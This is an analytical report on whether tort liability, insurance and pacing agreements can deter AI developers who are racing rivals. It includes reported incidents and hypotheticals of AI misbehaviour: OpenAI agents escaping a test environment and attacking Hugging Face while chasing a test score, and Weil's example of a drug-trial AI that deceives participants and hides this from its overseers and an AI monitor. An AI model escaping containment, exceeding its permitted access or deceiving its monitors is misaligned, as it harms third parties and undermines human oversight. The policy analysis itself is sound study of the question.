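# Can liability deter AI developers who race rivals that would build anyway?

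## How liability deters, and what competition changes

Tort law lets people who have been harmed sue whoever caused the harm and collect money, called damages. It covers car crashes, botched operations, defective products and most other civil wrongs except broken contracts. Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them gives anyone who creates a risk a reason to be careful. People who propose liability to make artificial intelligence safer mostly have this deterrent effect in mind.

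Frontier developers, the firms that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, are already subject to tort law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, whether or not the victim signed a contract. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan goes further, calling the rules that bind developers in advance "anemic" and expecting tort law to do most of the governing until that changes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also describes tort liability as America's default mechanism for governing frontier development. But in 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues knew of little if any case law on the makers of general-purpose models, so the argument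 relies heavily on theory, which starts with a firm that has no rivals.

### A single firm with no rivals

Suppose a company without competitors is about to release a model that could cause one kind of accident, which would cost strangers $100 million. The company can spend nothing, $3 million, or $6 million on testing and safeguards. The figures come from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002), which doesn't specify a currency or an industry; this report adds the dollars and the AI company.

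| Precautions | Cost ($m) | Chance of accident | Expected harm ($m) | Cost plus expected harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Expected harm is the size of the loss multiplied by its chance. The first $3 million of precautions removes $5 million of expected harm, which is a good bargain for society. The next $3 million removes only $2 million, which is a bad one. Moderate precautions are therefore best, even though they leave a one-in-ten chance of an accident. (The economist's aim is to keep the total cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible, which is a different thing from making accidents as rare as possible.)

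If nobody can sue, the company bears none of the $100 million and spends nothing on precautions. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The company then bears the amount in the last column of the table, so it chooses moderate precautions, where that amount is lowest. Under negligence, a firm must pay only for harm that results from its failure to take reasonable care. If the court treats moderate precautions as reasonable, the company spends $3 million on them and owes nothing more, because it would expect to pay $15 million if it spent nothing. Under either rule, the company takes each precaution that costs less than the liability it avoids.

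Under strict liability, a court needs to know only how large the harm was. Under negligence, it must also work out which precautions were worth taking, which may be hard when experts do not know either. Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law who wants to widen developers' liability, argues in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that a victim in a negligence case would have to name a specific measure that would have prevented the injury, at a time when nobody knows how to build a safe system.

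Negligence also differs from strict liability in that it governs how carefully a firm does something, but mostly not whether or how often the firm does it. This difference matters more once firms start racing. In Weil's example of a driver who hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making. Similarly, a court would not normally consider a claim that a developer should never have built a certain model. In the table, a company that takes moderate precautions still imposes $10 million of expected harm on strangers, and under negligence it pays for none of it. Shavell (2005) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that such a firm will engage in the activity too much, whereas a strictly liable firm weighs the full cost before it starts. Negligence is nonetheless the dominant rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially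 dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Negligence is therefore poorly suited to controlling whether developers train the next model and when they release it.

### When the firm expects to pay less than the harm

All this assumes that the company expects to pay the whole $100 million. The company responds to its expected liability, which is the damages it would have to pay multiplied by the chance of having to pay them. If something halves that figure, moderate precautions under strict liability still cost $3 million but now save the company only $2.5 million, so it stops taking them.

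Several ordinary things could cause this halving. Victims may not know whom to sue. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe. Or the firm may not have the money. If a court could collect at most $50 million from the company, the company has no financial reason to care about the other $50 million. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem acute among companies that sell legal help from AI, many of them young and thinly funded. But even a rich company is judgment-proof if the disaster is big enough. Weil told AXRP that liability insurance tends to top out at around $10 billion, and his interviewer, Daniel Filan, estimated that this would cover about a thousand deaths at the value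 US regulators place on a life.

Negligence deters better here. With the bill capped at $50 million, a careless company expects to pay $7.5 million and a careful one still owes nothing, so spending $3 million on care remains cheaper. In this example, the cap would have to fall below $20 million before carelessness became cheaper. Shavell proves more generally that a shortage of assets weakens care under negligence only once assets fall well short of the harm. This advantage depends on a court that can tell careful firms from careless ones.

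The damages a firm pays can also shrink when more than one firm is to blame, as when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Under several liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can make any one of them pay the whole, and that firm must then try to recover the others' shares from them. Weil says that most US states follow the joint and several rule, though Cohen and Grabiak (1987), writing for the research service of the US Congress, counted about half the states as having recently modified or abolished it. Kornhauser and Revesz (2000) conclude in *Joint Tortfeasors* that neither rule always deters better, because the result depends on how solvent the defendants are. Shavell adds that when firms act independently and strict liability splits one loss among them, each faces only part of the loss and takes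 too little care. Under negligence, a firm that is careless while the others are careful faces the whole loss.

Finally, the victim must show that the defendant caused the harm. Under the usual test, but-for causation, this means showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. In Shavell's example, a surgeon who operates negligently is not liable for the death of a patient who would have died on the table anyway. To apply the test, a court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly and everybody else had carried on as before. For an AI developer, "everybody else" includes its rivals, whose models may be nearly as capable and already on sale.

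### Three meanings of "they would build it anyway"

Competition makes precautions more expensive, even before any dispute about causation, because a company can lose business to a rival while it tests. If the company in the table would lose more than $2 million this way, moderate precautions would cost it more than the $5 million they save, and full strict liability would no longer give it enough reason to take them. Most of that lost business is not a loss to society, because the competitor serves the customers instead, so the precautions cost the company more than they cost society. How much developers actually stand to gain from winning, compared with the liability they face, is an empirical question.

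In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that competition can lower spending on safety even when liability, regulation and market pressure are all in place. They acknowledge that their argument assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which may not exist. Drug companies also gain from speed, and they argue that these companies have not raced each other to the bottom because regulation, liability and market forces have made failures costly enough. The worry about competition is now standard, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists competitive dynamics as a category of risk, defined as a race that makes unsafe releases more likely. Because that definition assumes the effect, the listing doesn't show that the effect is large.

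The excuse that a rival would build the system anyway is separate from the cost of delay. It concerns a developer's counterfactual contribution, which is the difference its conduct makes to total risk, given what its rivals would do in its place. The excuse can mean three different things, and they have very different consequences for deterrence.

If developer A holds back, developer B may well release an equally dangerous model that injures other people, but this does not change A's incentive to be careful. People injured by A's model would still sue A, and $3 million of precautions would still cut A's liability by $5 million. Weil stresses that AI differs from carbon emissions in this respect, because a particular system harms a particular person, who knows (or can hope to find out) whose system it was. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* (Kornhauser, 2013) finds that when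 each defendant has caused a separate injury, plain several liability already makes each one bear the right costs.

The claim does support a narrower argument about quitting. If B would simply pick up A's customers, A's departure removes little of the total risk. Askell and colleagues describe an extreme case in a footnote, in which the winner of a race thinks its own system is worse than no system but releases it anyway, because it expects that a rival's release would leave it even worse off. That gives A a reason to stay in the market, but not to skip testing. If B faces the same liability, it also has a reason to test, so the difficult case is when no court can reach B.

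The excuse weakens deterrence far more when it means that the same attacker would have got the same help from a rival's existing model. van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a criminal who uses a carelessly released system to write a computer worm. They stipulate that he could not have done so without that system, or if the system had had reasonably effective safeguards. But if B's model had also been available, and was just as capable and just as poorly guarded, the victims would have suffered the same loss however careful A had been. On a simple reading of the but-for test, A would then owe them nothing. If the criminal had used B's model instead, B could have made the same argument about A's. Each firm would escape liability because of the other's carelessness, and neither would have any financial reason to spend the $3 million.

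Whether courts would reason this way is a legal question, but it affects how well liability deters. If they made A pay even though B's model was available, both A and B would have a reason to add safeguards, and once both had done so the attacker would have to look elsewhere. A's excuse also lasts only until B guards its model properly, because the attacker could not then have got the same help there. The excuse is therefore weakest for the last careless firm in an otherwise careful industry and strongest where every firm is careless, which is where deterrence is most needed.

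The remaining claim is that one firm's progress speeds up its rivals, whose models then do the harm. This claim is often lumped in with the argument that rivals would build anyway, but it has the opposite implication, because it makes a developer's contribution to risk larger than the harm its own models cause. Askell and colleagues argue that a firm that cuts safety spending to move faster improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut their safety spending too. They also note that firms behind the leader can free-ride on its research. Suppose A releases early, B drops its own moderate precautions to keep up, and B's chance of a $100 million accident rises from 10 to 15 per cent. A's early release has then added $5 million of expected harm, but B's victims will sue B, whose model hurt them, and A will probably pay nothing.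 So if the claim is true, liability for the harm that a firm's own models do will under-deter the leader of a race even when courts apply it perfectly and every firm can pay. A developer whose releases make its rivals hurry also cannot maintain that those rivals would have built the same thing, at the same time and with the same care, whatever it did.

There are four competing positions on how to deal with a race between AI developers. The first is that racing keeps liability from deterring them, so rules or agreements are needed instead. The second is that liability works because it binds every competitor. The third is that rivals should have to pay for one another's catastrophes, and the fourth is that the law should limit what developers owe. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether "a rival would have done it anyway" is a defence in court, and whether courts can divide damages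 by market share or by the risk each firm created. They also disagree about whether the prize for winning outweighs expected liability, how people and developers behave when they think someone else would do the same thing, and whether liability drives dangerous work to foreign or thinly funded firms. The remaining disputes are whether a developer escapes liability by publishing a model for anyone to download, and whether government contracts and national security shield developers from liability.

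## The case that a race defeats liability and that rules or agreements must do the work

People who think that a race defeats liability argue roughly as follows:

1. If one developer holds back, its rivals build much the same thing, so total risk barely changes.
2. The developer that holds back loses the market to them.
3. Damages come years later, and victims may never collect them.
4. Some rivals are out of the courts' reach and face no damages at all.
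5. So the threat of damages will not make developers hold back, and rules or agreements must do it instead.

This chain of argument is a composite, but people do hold its individual steps. Joe Benton, a former member of a safety team at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies must either carry on or stop and let "other, less conscientious people take their place", as Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look careful without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable rival.

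The argument does not depend on all of these claims. A developer that cares only about money will ignore liability if holding back costs it more than the damages it would avoid. Neither the lost business nor the weakness of damages is enough on its own to defeat liability, because large enough damages would outweigh the lost business if victims could collect them fully and promptly, and even a small chance of a lawsuit would be reason enough to hold back if doing so cost nothing.

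Take the company from the earlier example, which could spend $3 million to cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 15 to 10 per cent. Under strict liability, $2 million of lost business was enough to make that a bad deal. Delay can do the same without any rivals. If the company would pay ten years from now, and discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, the $100 million is worth about $39 million today and the precautions save it only $1.9 million. Negligence is harder to defeat, because a careful company owes nothing. The company would have to lose more than $12 million of business before carelessness paid, or about $2.8 million if damages came ten years late. So a mild race can undo strict liability, whereas it takes a fierce race or a slow court to undo negligence. (Negligence, however, does little to control whether a developer builds the model at all.)

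The claim that one firm's restraint barely changes total risk strengthens the argument for liability, since victims can still sue a developer over its own model, whatever its rivals build. The claim does weaken conscience as a motive, because someone who would give up profit to make the world safer has no reason to do so if the world gets no safer.

The argument applies even when courts can reach every rival. Two American firms, both fully exposed to American courts, could race each other in this way. Rivals that courts cannot reach make the problem worse, because they can take customers without paying for the harm they do, and because much of the danger may remain even if liability deters everyone else.

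But even if liability fails, the conclusion that rules or agreements must do what liability can't assumes that they would not fail for the same reasons, and that premise is missing from the list. It is plausible for the problems of time and money, because a regulator can demand a test before release, which makes it much less important whether the developer could pay for a disaster afterwards. It is much less plausible for the problem of rivals abroad.

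### Tort law as a gap-filler

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis but still see a use for liability. They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They want tort law to fill the gap until meaningful regulation exists and to support it afterwards.

Some of their reasons for not relying on tort law concern the courts. A claim can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, so judges get few chances to make new law. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think it unfair. And some harms, such as election interference, are hard to treat as an injury or property damage that somebody could sue over.

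Another reason matters more in a race, which is that liability works through a developer's own estimate of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about a "winner's curse", in which the firms that deploy most eagerly are the ones that judge their models safest, however irrationally. Suppose the company in the example wrongly puts its chance of an accident at 1 per cent. It then expects to pay $1 million and sees no point in spending $3 million. When several competitors make such estimates, the one that most underestimates the danger may well release first, and its carelessness may then weaken the others' incentives to be careful. A rule that requires every developer to take the same precautions does not depend on their estimates.

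They still want to keep tort law, for reasons that would apply even under a good regulator. Courts judge each case on its facts after the event, so nobody has to rewrite the rules every time the technology changes. An industry may find it harder to capture the courts of fifty states than one agency. A developer that breaks a safety rule gives its victims strong evidence of negligence, so it risks damages as well as a fine. Because following the rules is not normally a complete defence, developers have a reason to do more than the rules require.

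Competitors' carelessness is not a complete defence either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary AI standards already matter in negligence cases. If they are right, an agreement among developers on safety standards would help victims in court even if nobody enforced it directly.

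The gap-filler view is more modest than the chain of premises and easier to defend, since it needs liability to deter only somewhat, but it doesn't define how much that is. The gap has also lasted. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in May 2024, and in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still offering an early outline of what legislation on frontier AI might contain.

### Slowing together

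On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By the next day it had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. Their explanation, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories know the companies from the inside, so the letter is good evidence of how they see their choices. It is weaker evidence of what a slower firm would lose, because it is convenient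 for a developer to believe that it cannot slow down alone.

This kind of problem is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose that A and B are both identical to the company in the example, that strict liability works perfectly, and that a firm that takes precautions alone loses $4 million of business to the other. The table shows how much each firm gains or loses compared with when neither takes precautions.

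| | B takes precautions | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes precautions** | A gains $2m, B gains $2m | A loses $2m, B gains $4m |
| **A does not** | A gains $4m, B loses $2m | No change for either |

Whatever B does, A is $2 million better off without precautions, and the same is true of B. So neither takes them, although both would be better off if both did. An agreement to take precautions solves this because customers no longer have a quicker rival to go to. But each firm could still gain by cheating, so each needs a way to check on the other.

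Each firm gains $2 million from the agreement because the precautions cost it $3 million and save it $5 million in expected damages. Without liability, slowing down together would cost each firm $3 million, and firms that cared only about money would not want the agreement. A weak threat of damages therefore gives firms less financial reason to agree, though executives might still want an agreement if they fear the harm for other reasons.

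Amodei seems to fear it for other reasons. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on safety could keep up. Two things had changed his mind. Developers were increasingly using AI to build its successors, and in July about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment, after which hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps:

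- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they could check whether it really follows the safety practices it claims to follow. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They might, for example, agree that a model able to break into software by itself must pass certain tests before its developer trains it further. They might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.
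- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all, while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

The evaluators would do the checking that an agreement needs. Amodei prefers regulation to a voluntary agreement because regulation also covers firms that do not want to cooperate. But laws take time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

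In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that one firm's restraint can make a difference because careful firms pull others along. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, and he concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". The critic Nathan Calvin has pointed out that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. His list of complaints, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also includes a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place".

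### The antitrust problem

A cartel makes money by getting competitors to hold back together, which is close to what the table describes. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, including bare agreements to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the US law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint promise to develop AI more slowly could fall into this category, and that a safety justification would then probably not save it. According to the guide, a court would see a promise to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each firm set its own timetable, but firms could then go on racing.

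Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce antitrust law, responded within days. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he gave his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) records that a month earlier he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious". Such competition is likely to reassure an antitrust official, but it is also what worries people concerned about a race.

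Others thought the waiver unnecessary. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and did not need a waiver to talk to them. Several antitrust experts noted that US authorities had said competitors may share information on cybersecurity. These answers don't quite address the request, because Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. A joint limit is legally much riskier than a shared warning about a software flaw. By October the Trump administration was calling the industry's bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

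Congress could avoid this difficulty by imposing the same limits on every developer. The firms would then not need an agreement among themselves or a waiver. This is a good reason to prefer rules to agreements, if Congress can be persuaded to pass them.

### Rivals abroad and rivals at home

Developers can move abroad to escape regulation as well as liability. A rule might even give a developer more reason to leave, because it imposes a certain cost now, while damages are an uncertain cost later. How often firms move for such reasons is an empirical question. But even if no American firm moved, an American rule on training would not by itself slow down a Chinese developer in China. Amodei's third step addresses this, but neither government welcomed the plan at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the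 grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* newspaper called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The US has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, but a hotline does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Governments can also restrict the chips that foreign developers need, which courts cannot do by awarding damages.

The objection about rivals at home is that the leading companies would write rules that suit themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established firms could afford to comply. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. The objection is weaker against some designs. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, summarises an earlier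 proposal of Amodei's that would require outside testing only for powerful models above a computing-power threshold. Most small firms would be exempt, but a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders would not. An agreement can also both make the world safer and protect incumbents, so showing that Anthropic would profit does not show that the danger is invented.

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout objects that a cartel of AI companies could make itself immune to the usual pressures of liability, and that companies can share safety information without one. She also thinks liability deters earlier than the race argument implies, because investors will not fund products that carry a high risk of damages. If so, it matters less that judgments arrive years late, since investors can react to the risk today. But investors respond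 only to damages they expect the company to pay, so they add little deterrence against a disaster that would cost far more than the company is worth. Like executives, they can also be tempted by the prize for winning.

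## The case that liability works because it binds every competitor

Advocates of liability point out that the same rule applies to every developer a court can reach. A firm that skips safeguards saves money on them but has to pay for the additional accidents, so it gains less by being careless. Advocates add that liable firms will look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Even Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, which criticizes these advocates, grants that they "have a point" when they say liability could start a "race to the top" in safety.

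Two hypothetical companies, like the one in the earlier example, can each spend $3 million to cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 15 to 10 per cent, but only one does. To show how far the first claim holds, the table adds up each company's spending on precautions and its expected damages.

| Liability rule | Careful firm | Careless firm | Who has lower costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $3m | $0 | Careless firm, by $3m |
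| Strict liability for both | $13m | $15m | Careful firm, by $2m |
| Negligence for both | $3m | $15m | Careful firm, by $12m |
| Strict liability for the careful firm only | $13m | $0 | Careless firm, by $13m |
| Negligence for the careful firm only | $3m | $0 | Careless firm, by $3m |

If courts can reach both firms, the careful one has lower costs under either strict liability or negligence, so its rival cannot undercut it on price. If courts can reach only the careful firm, strict liability makes its position much worse, because it pays $10 million for the accidents that still happen while its rival pays nothing. Negligence does not add this cost.

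The table leaves out speed. If the careful firm also loses $4 million of business to its quicker rival, as supposed earlier, strict liability no longer puts it ahead. So liability must bind both firms, and the damages must also be large enough. In this example, precautions cost a firm $7 million, including the lost business. Each firm would take them, whatever the other did, if it had to pay more than $140 million for an accident instead of $100 million. Since the victims lost only $100 million, the extra $40 million needs a justification, and Gabriel Weil has proposed one.

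### Strict liability and the search for new precautions

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a gap-filler. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main tool for governing AI and that other policies should fill the gaps. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he notes that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable models while outsiders bear most of the risk. His argument, which is not mainly about competition, is that developers should pay for that risk through strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages.

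Courts already apply strict liability to activities that stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care, such as blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil says he thinks frontier AI development belongs with them, and gives the attack by OpenAI's agents as an example. OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them and tested the agents in an isolated environment, but they still got out. Weil says these precautions were not obviously careless, so a negligence claim might fail. Under strict liability OpenAI would have to pay regardless, which would give it a reason to find out which precautions would have worked.

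A regulator can only require precautions that somebody has already thought of, and Weil argues that negligence has much the same limitation, because reasonable care usually means established practice. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to wait. Weil told AXRP that he wants a developer that isn't confident in a system to hold it back for, say, six months until better tools for examining it exist. In a race, waiting may set a developer back more than any other precaution, and a court applying negligence would rarely find a firm careless for not waiting. In a commentary on SB 1047, a California safety bill, the Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that developers should face consequences for a catastrophe even if the state's attorney general cannot prove that their safety plans were inadequate.

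However, liability gives firms too little incentive to research safeguards that rivals can copy. Suppose a new safeguard costs $8 million to develop and would save each of two firms $5 million in damages. The research is worth doing because it would save the firms $10 million together, but neither would pay for it alone. Weil accepts this and suggests prizes, subsidies and government investment in safety research.

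### Insurance as a condition of release

Weil also wants legislatures to make developers carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy a model unless it bought a policy or raised enough capital from investors to insure itself.

An insurance requirement would affect a racing firm sooner than the threat of a lawsuit, because the firm would pay a premium when it deployed the model, whereas damages might come ten years later. The firm would also have to convince an insurer, which would lose money if the model caused a disaster but gain nothing if the firm beat its rivals. That helps with the "winner's curse" that worried van der Merwe and colleagues, in which the firm that most underestimates the danger releases first. After the Hugging Face attack, Weil added that the requirement should begin when a developer starts using a model internally,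 or even earlier, because the attack arose during OpenAI's internal testing.

Insurance depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticise the idea that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. If a developer owes its victims nothing, its insurer has nothing to pay out, and so has no reason to charge more for a dangerous model.

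Insurers have little experience of AI disasters to base a price on, and some might refuse to sell a policy. Under Weil's scheme, a developer that was refused insurance and lacked enough capital of its own could not deploy. He admits that this is partly regulation, since the state would forbid uninsured deployment in advance. The insurance requirement would slow a race more directly than the rest of his proposal, but it is also the part most like the rules his opponents prefer.

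### Making near misses expensive

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. No insurance covers these cases, a company cannot pay for a million deaths, and nobody could sue if everyone were dead. Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

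Weil's example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. The system has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and it hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill. Suppose 100 of them sue for $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would have the developers and deployers pay that $2 billion as punitive damages, beyond what the victims lost. Each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

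Suppose a developer wants to release this system before a rival does. It puts the chance of such a failure at 10 per cent and could halve that by delaying, which would cost $50 million in testing and lost business. (These figures are not Weil's.) With ordinary damages, delaying would save it $500,000 in expected liability, so it releases the system at once. With Weil's punitive damages, delaying would save it about $100 million, so it waits. The developer would also save money by making the catastrophe itself less likely, because the award rises and falls with that risk. Punitive damages can have this effect before any catastrophe happens, as long as the developer and its rival both expect a court to award them.

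Even then, the developer does not bear the whole risk. It pays the $2 billion only if there is a near miss, so if the chance of one is 10 per cent, it expects to pay $200 million. A jury could correct for this by awarding ten times as much, or $20 billion. Weil suggests something similar when he tells AXRP that courts should spread the liability for unrealised catastrophes across the cases that firms can pay for. But he also says that liability insurance tends to top out at $10 billion, which is half of that award.

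Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen, on which experts disagree widely. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem and have to guess before any system has failed. He also argues that inaccurate awards are acceptable as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction. That is true only if the firm can pay whatever the jury awards. If juries were equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion, the average award would be $10 billion, but a firm with $10 billion would expect to pay only $5.5 billion because it couldn't pay the larger award in full.

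US law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove in a case about AI. Weil says that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. But the Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed ordinary ones, and legislatures cannot repeal that limit. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times as large as ordinary ones.

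Weil concedes that the scheme fails if near misses are unlikely, because a developer could then take a large risk of catastrophe without expecting to pay for it. It also works badly if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents does little to prevent large ones. A developer might train its models to avoid the failures that lead to lawsuits and leave the worst dangers untouched. To discourage this, he would impose the largest punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but offers little evidence against them.

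### What Weil concedes about races

Weil lists "arms race dynamics" among the problems his account of AI risk may not fully capture. A firm would pay for harm done by its own models but not for making other firms less careful, such as when the release of an open model leads a competitor to rush a dangerous launch. He therefore accepts that antitrust exemptions and international coordination may be needed to slow a race. This position is closer to that of supporters of pacing agreements than the title of his article suggests.

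His other concessions concern developers that courts cannot reach or that cannot protect themselves. Liability alone does not stop a developer from moving its work to a more lenient country. A treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's court judgments would help a great deal, but Weil doubts that it is feasible. If a government nationalised AI development, private lawsuits would start to break down, though he notes that most regulation would too. A developer might be unable to stop a foreign state's hackers from stealing its model, however much it stood to lose. Weil accepts that this risk may require some direct regulation and government help with security.

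These are serious gaps, but they don't affect every race. Liability could still slow a race between two solvent American developers within reach of American courts. Weil does not say how large the damages would have to be to outweigh the reward for winning.

### Washington turns to lawsuits

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI developers (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). He held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. He said of developers generally, "They can slow down any time they want to."

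No law forces a developer to release a model, so in that sense Bessent is right. But the employees who signed the pacing letter were complaining about competitive pressure, which remains when the government refuses a shield. Refusing one keeps expected liability from falling but does not raise it. (The waiver that Amodei had asked for concerned antitrust law, and it would not have protected Anthropic from people its models had injured.)

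The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). In November, Baker Botts' *AI Legal Watch* (2026) also found that the administration was relying on existing legal powers and voluntary commitments. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes an "unlikely coalition" of support for the idea that extends well beyond the administration. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that a lawsuit is one of the main ways to get redress soon, since federal legislation is moving slowly.

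The DT Next editorial *Product liability* argues that lawsuits have forced the makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to change how they do business. Those companies had competitors too, so competition does not always stop liability from working. But the editorial doesn't separate the effect of lawsuits from that of regulation, and it calls liability an incomplete answer for AI.

Relying on lawsuits also assumes that victims can win them under existing law. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat in a work exercise, OpenAI would have been liable even if it had hired and trained him carefully. The law does not treat an AI agent as an employee or as a person with legal duties, and the main US hacking statute covers people who "intentionally" break in. Weil concludes that Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI or its staff were negligent, which he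 thinks could be quite difficult.

Treating AI agents as employees would solve only part of this problem. In Weil's analogy, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough with a customer at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI would probably have been liable for its agents, because they were trying to get a high score on a test that OpenAI had set, but probably not for a model pursuing an unintended goal it had picked up in training. Strict liability for developers would cover both cases.

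Other lawyers are more optimistic about existing law, up to a point. At an October panel for the Congressional Internet Caucus, Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, said that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law all offered ways to hold companies responsible (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company," he said. But the panellists thought liability would be harder to establish when nobody intended what an agent did, or when several parties had modified an open model. States can remove some of these obstacles. California's Assembly Bill 316, for example, limits the defences available in AI cases (Scarcella and Merken, 2026, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*).

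Even a strong legal claim deters nobody if the victim does not sue. Hugging Face knew who had attacked it. OpenAI could afford to pay and had published an account of its decision to weaken the models' safeguards. Yet Hugging Face did not seem inclined to sue when Weil wrote, soon after the attack.

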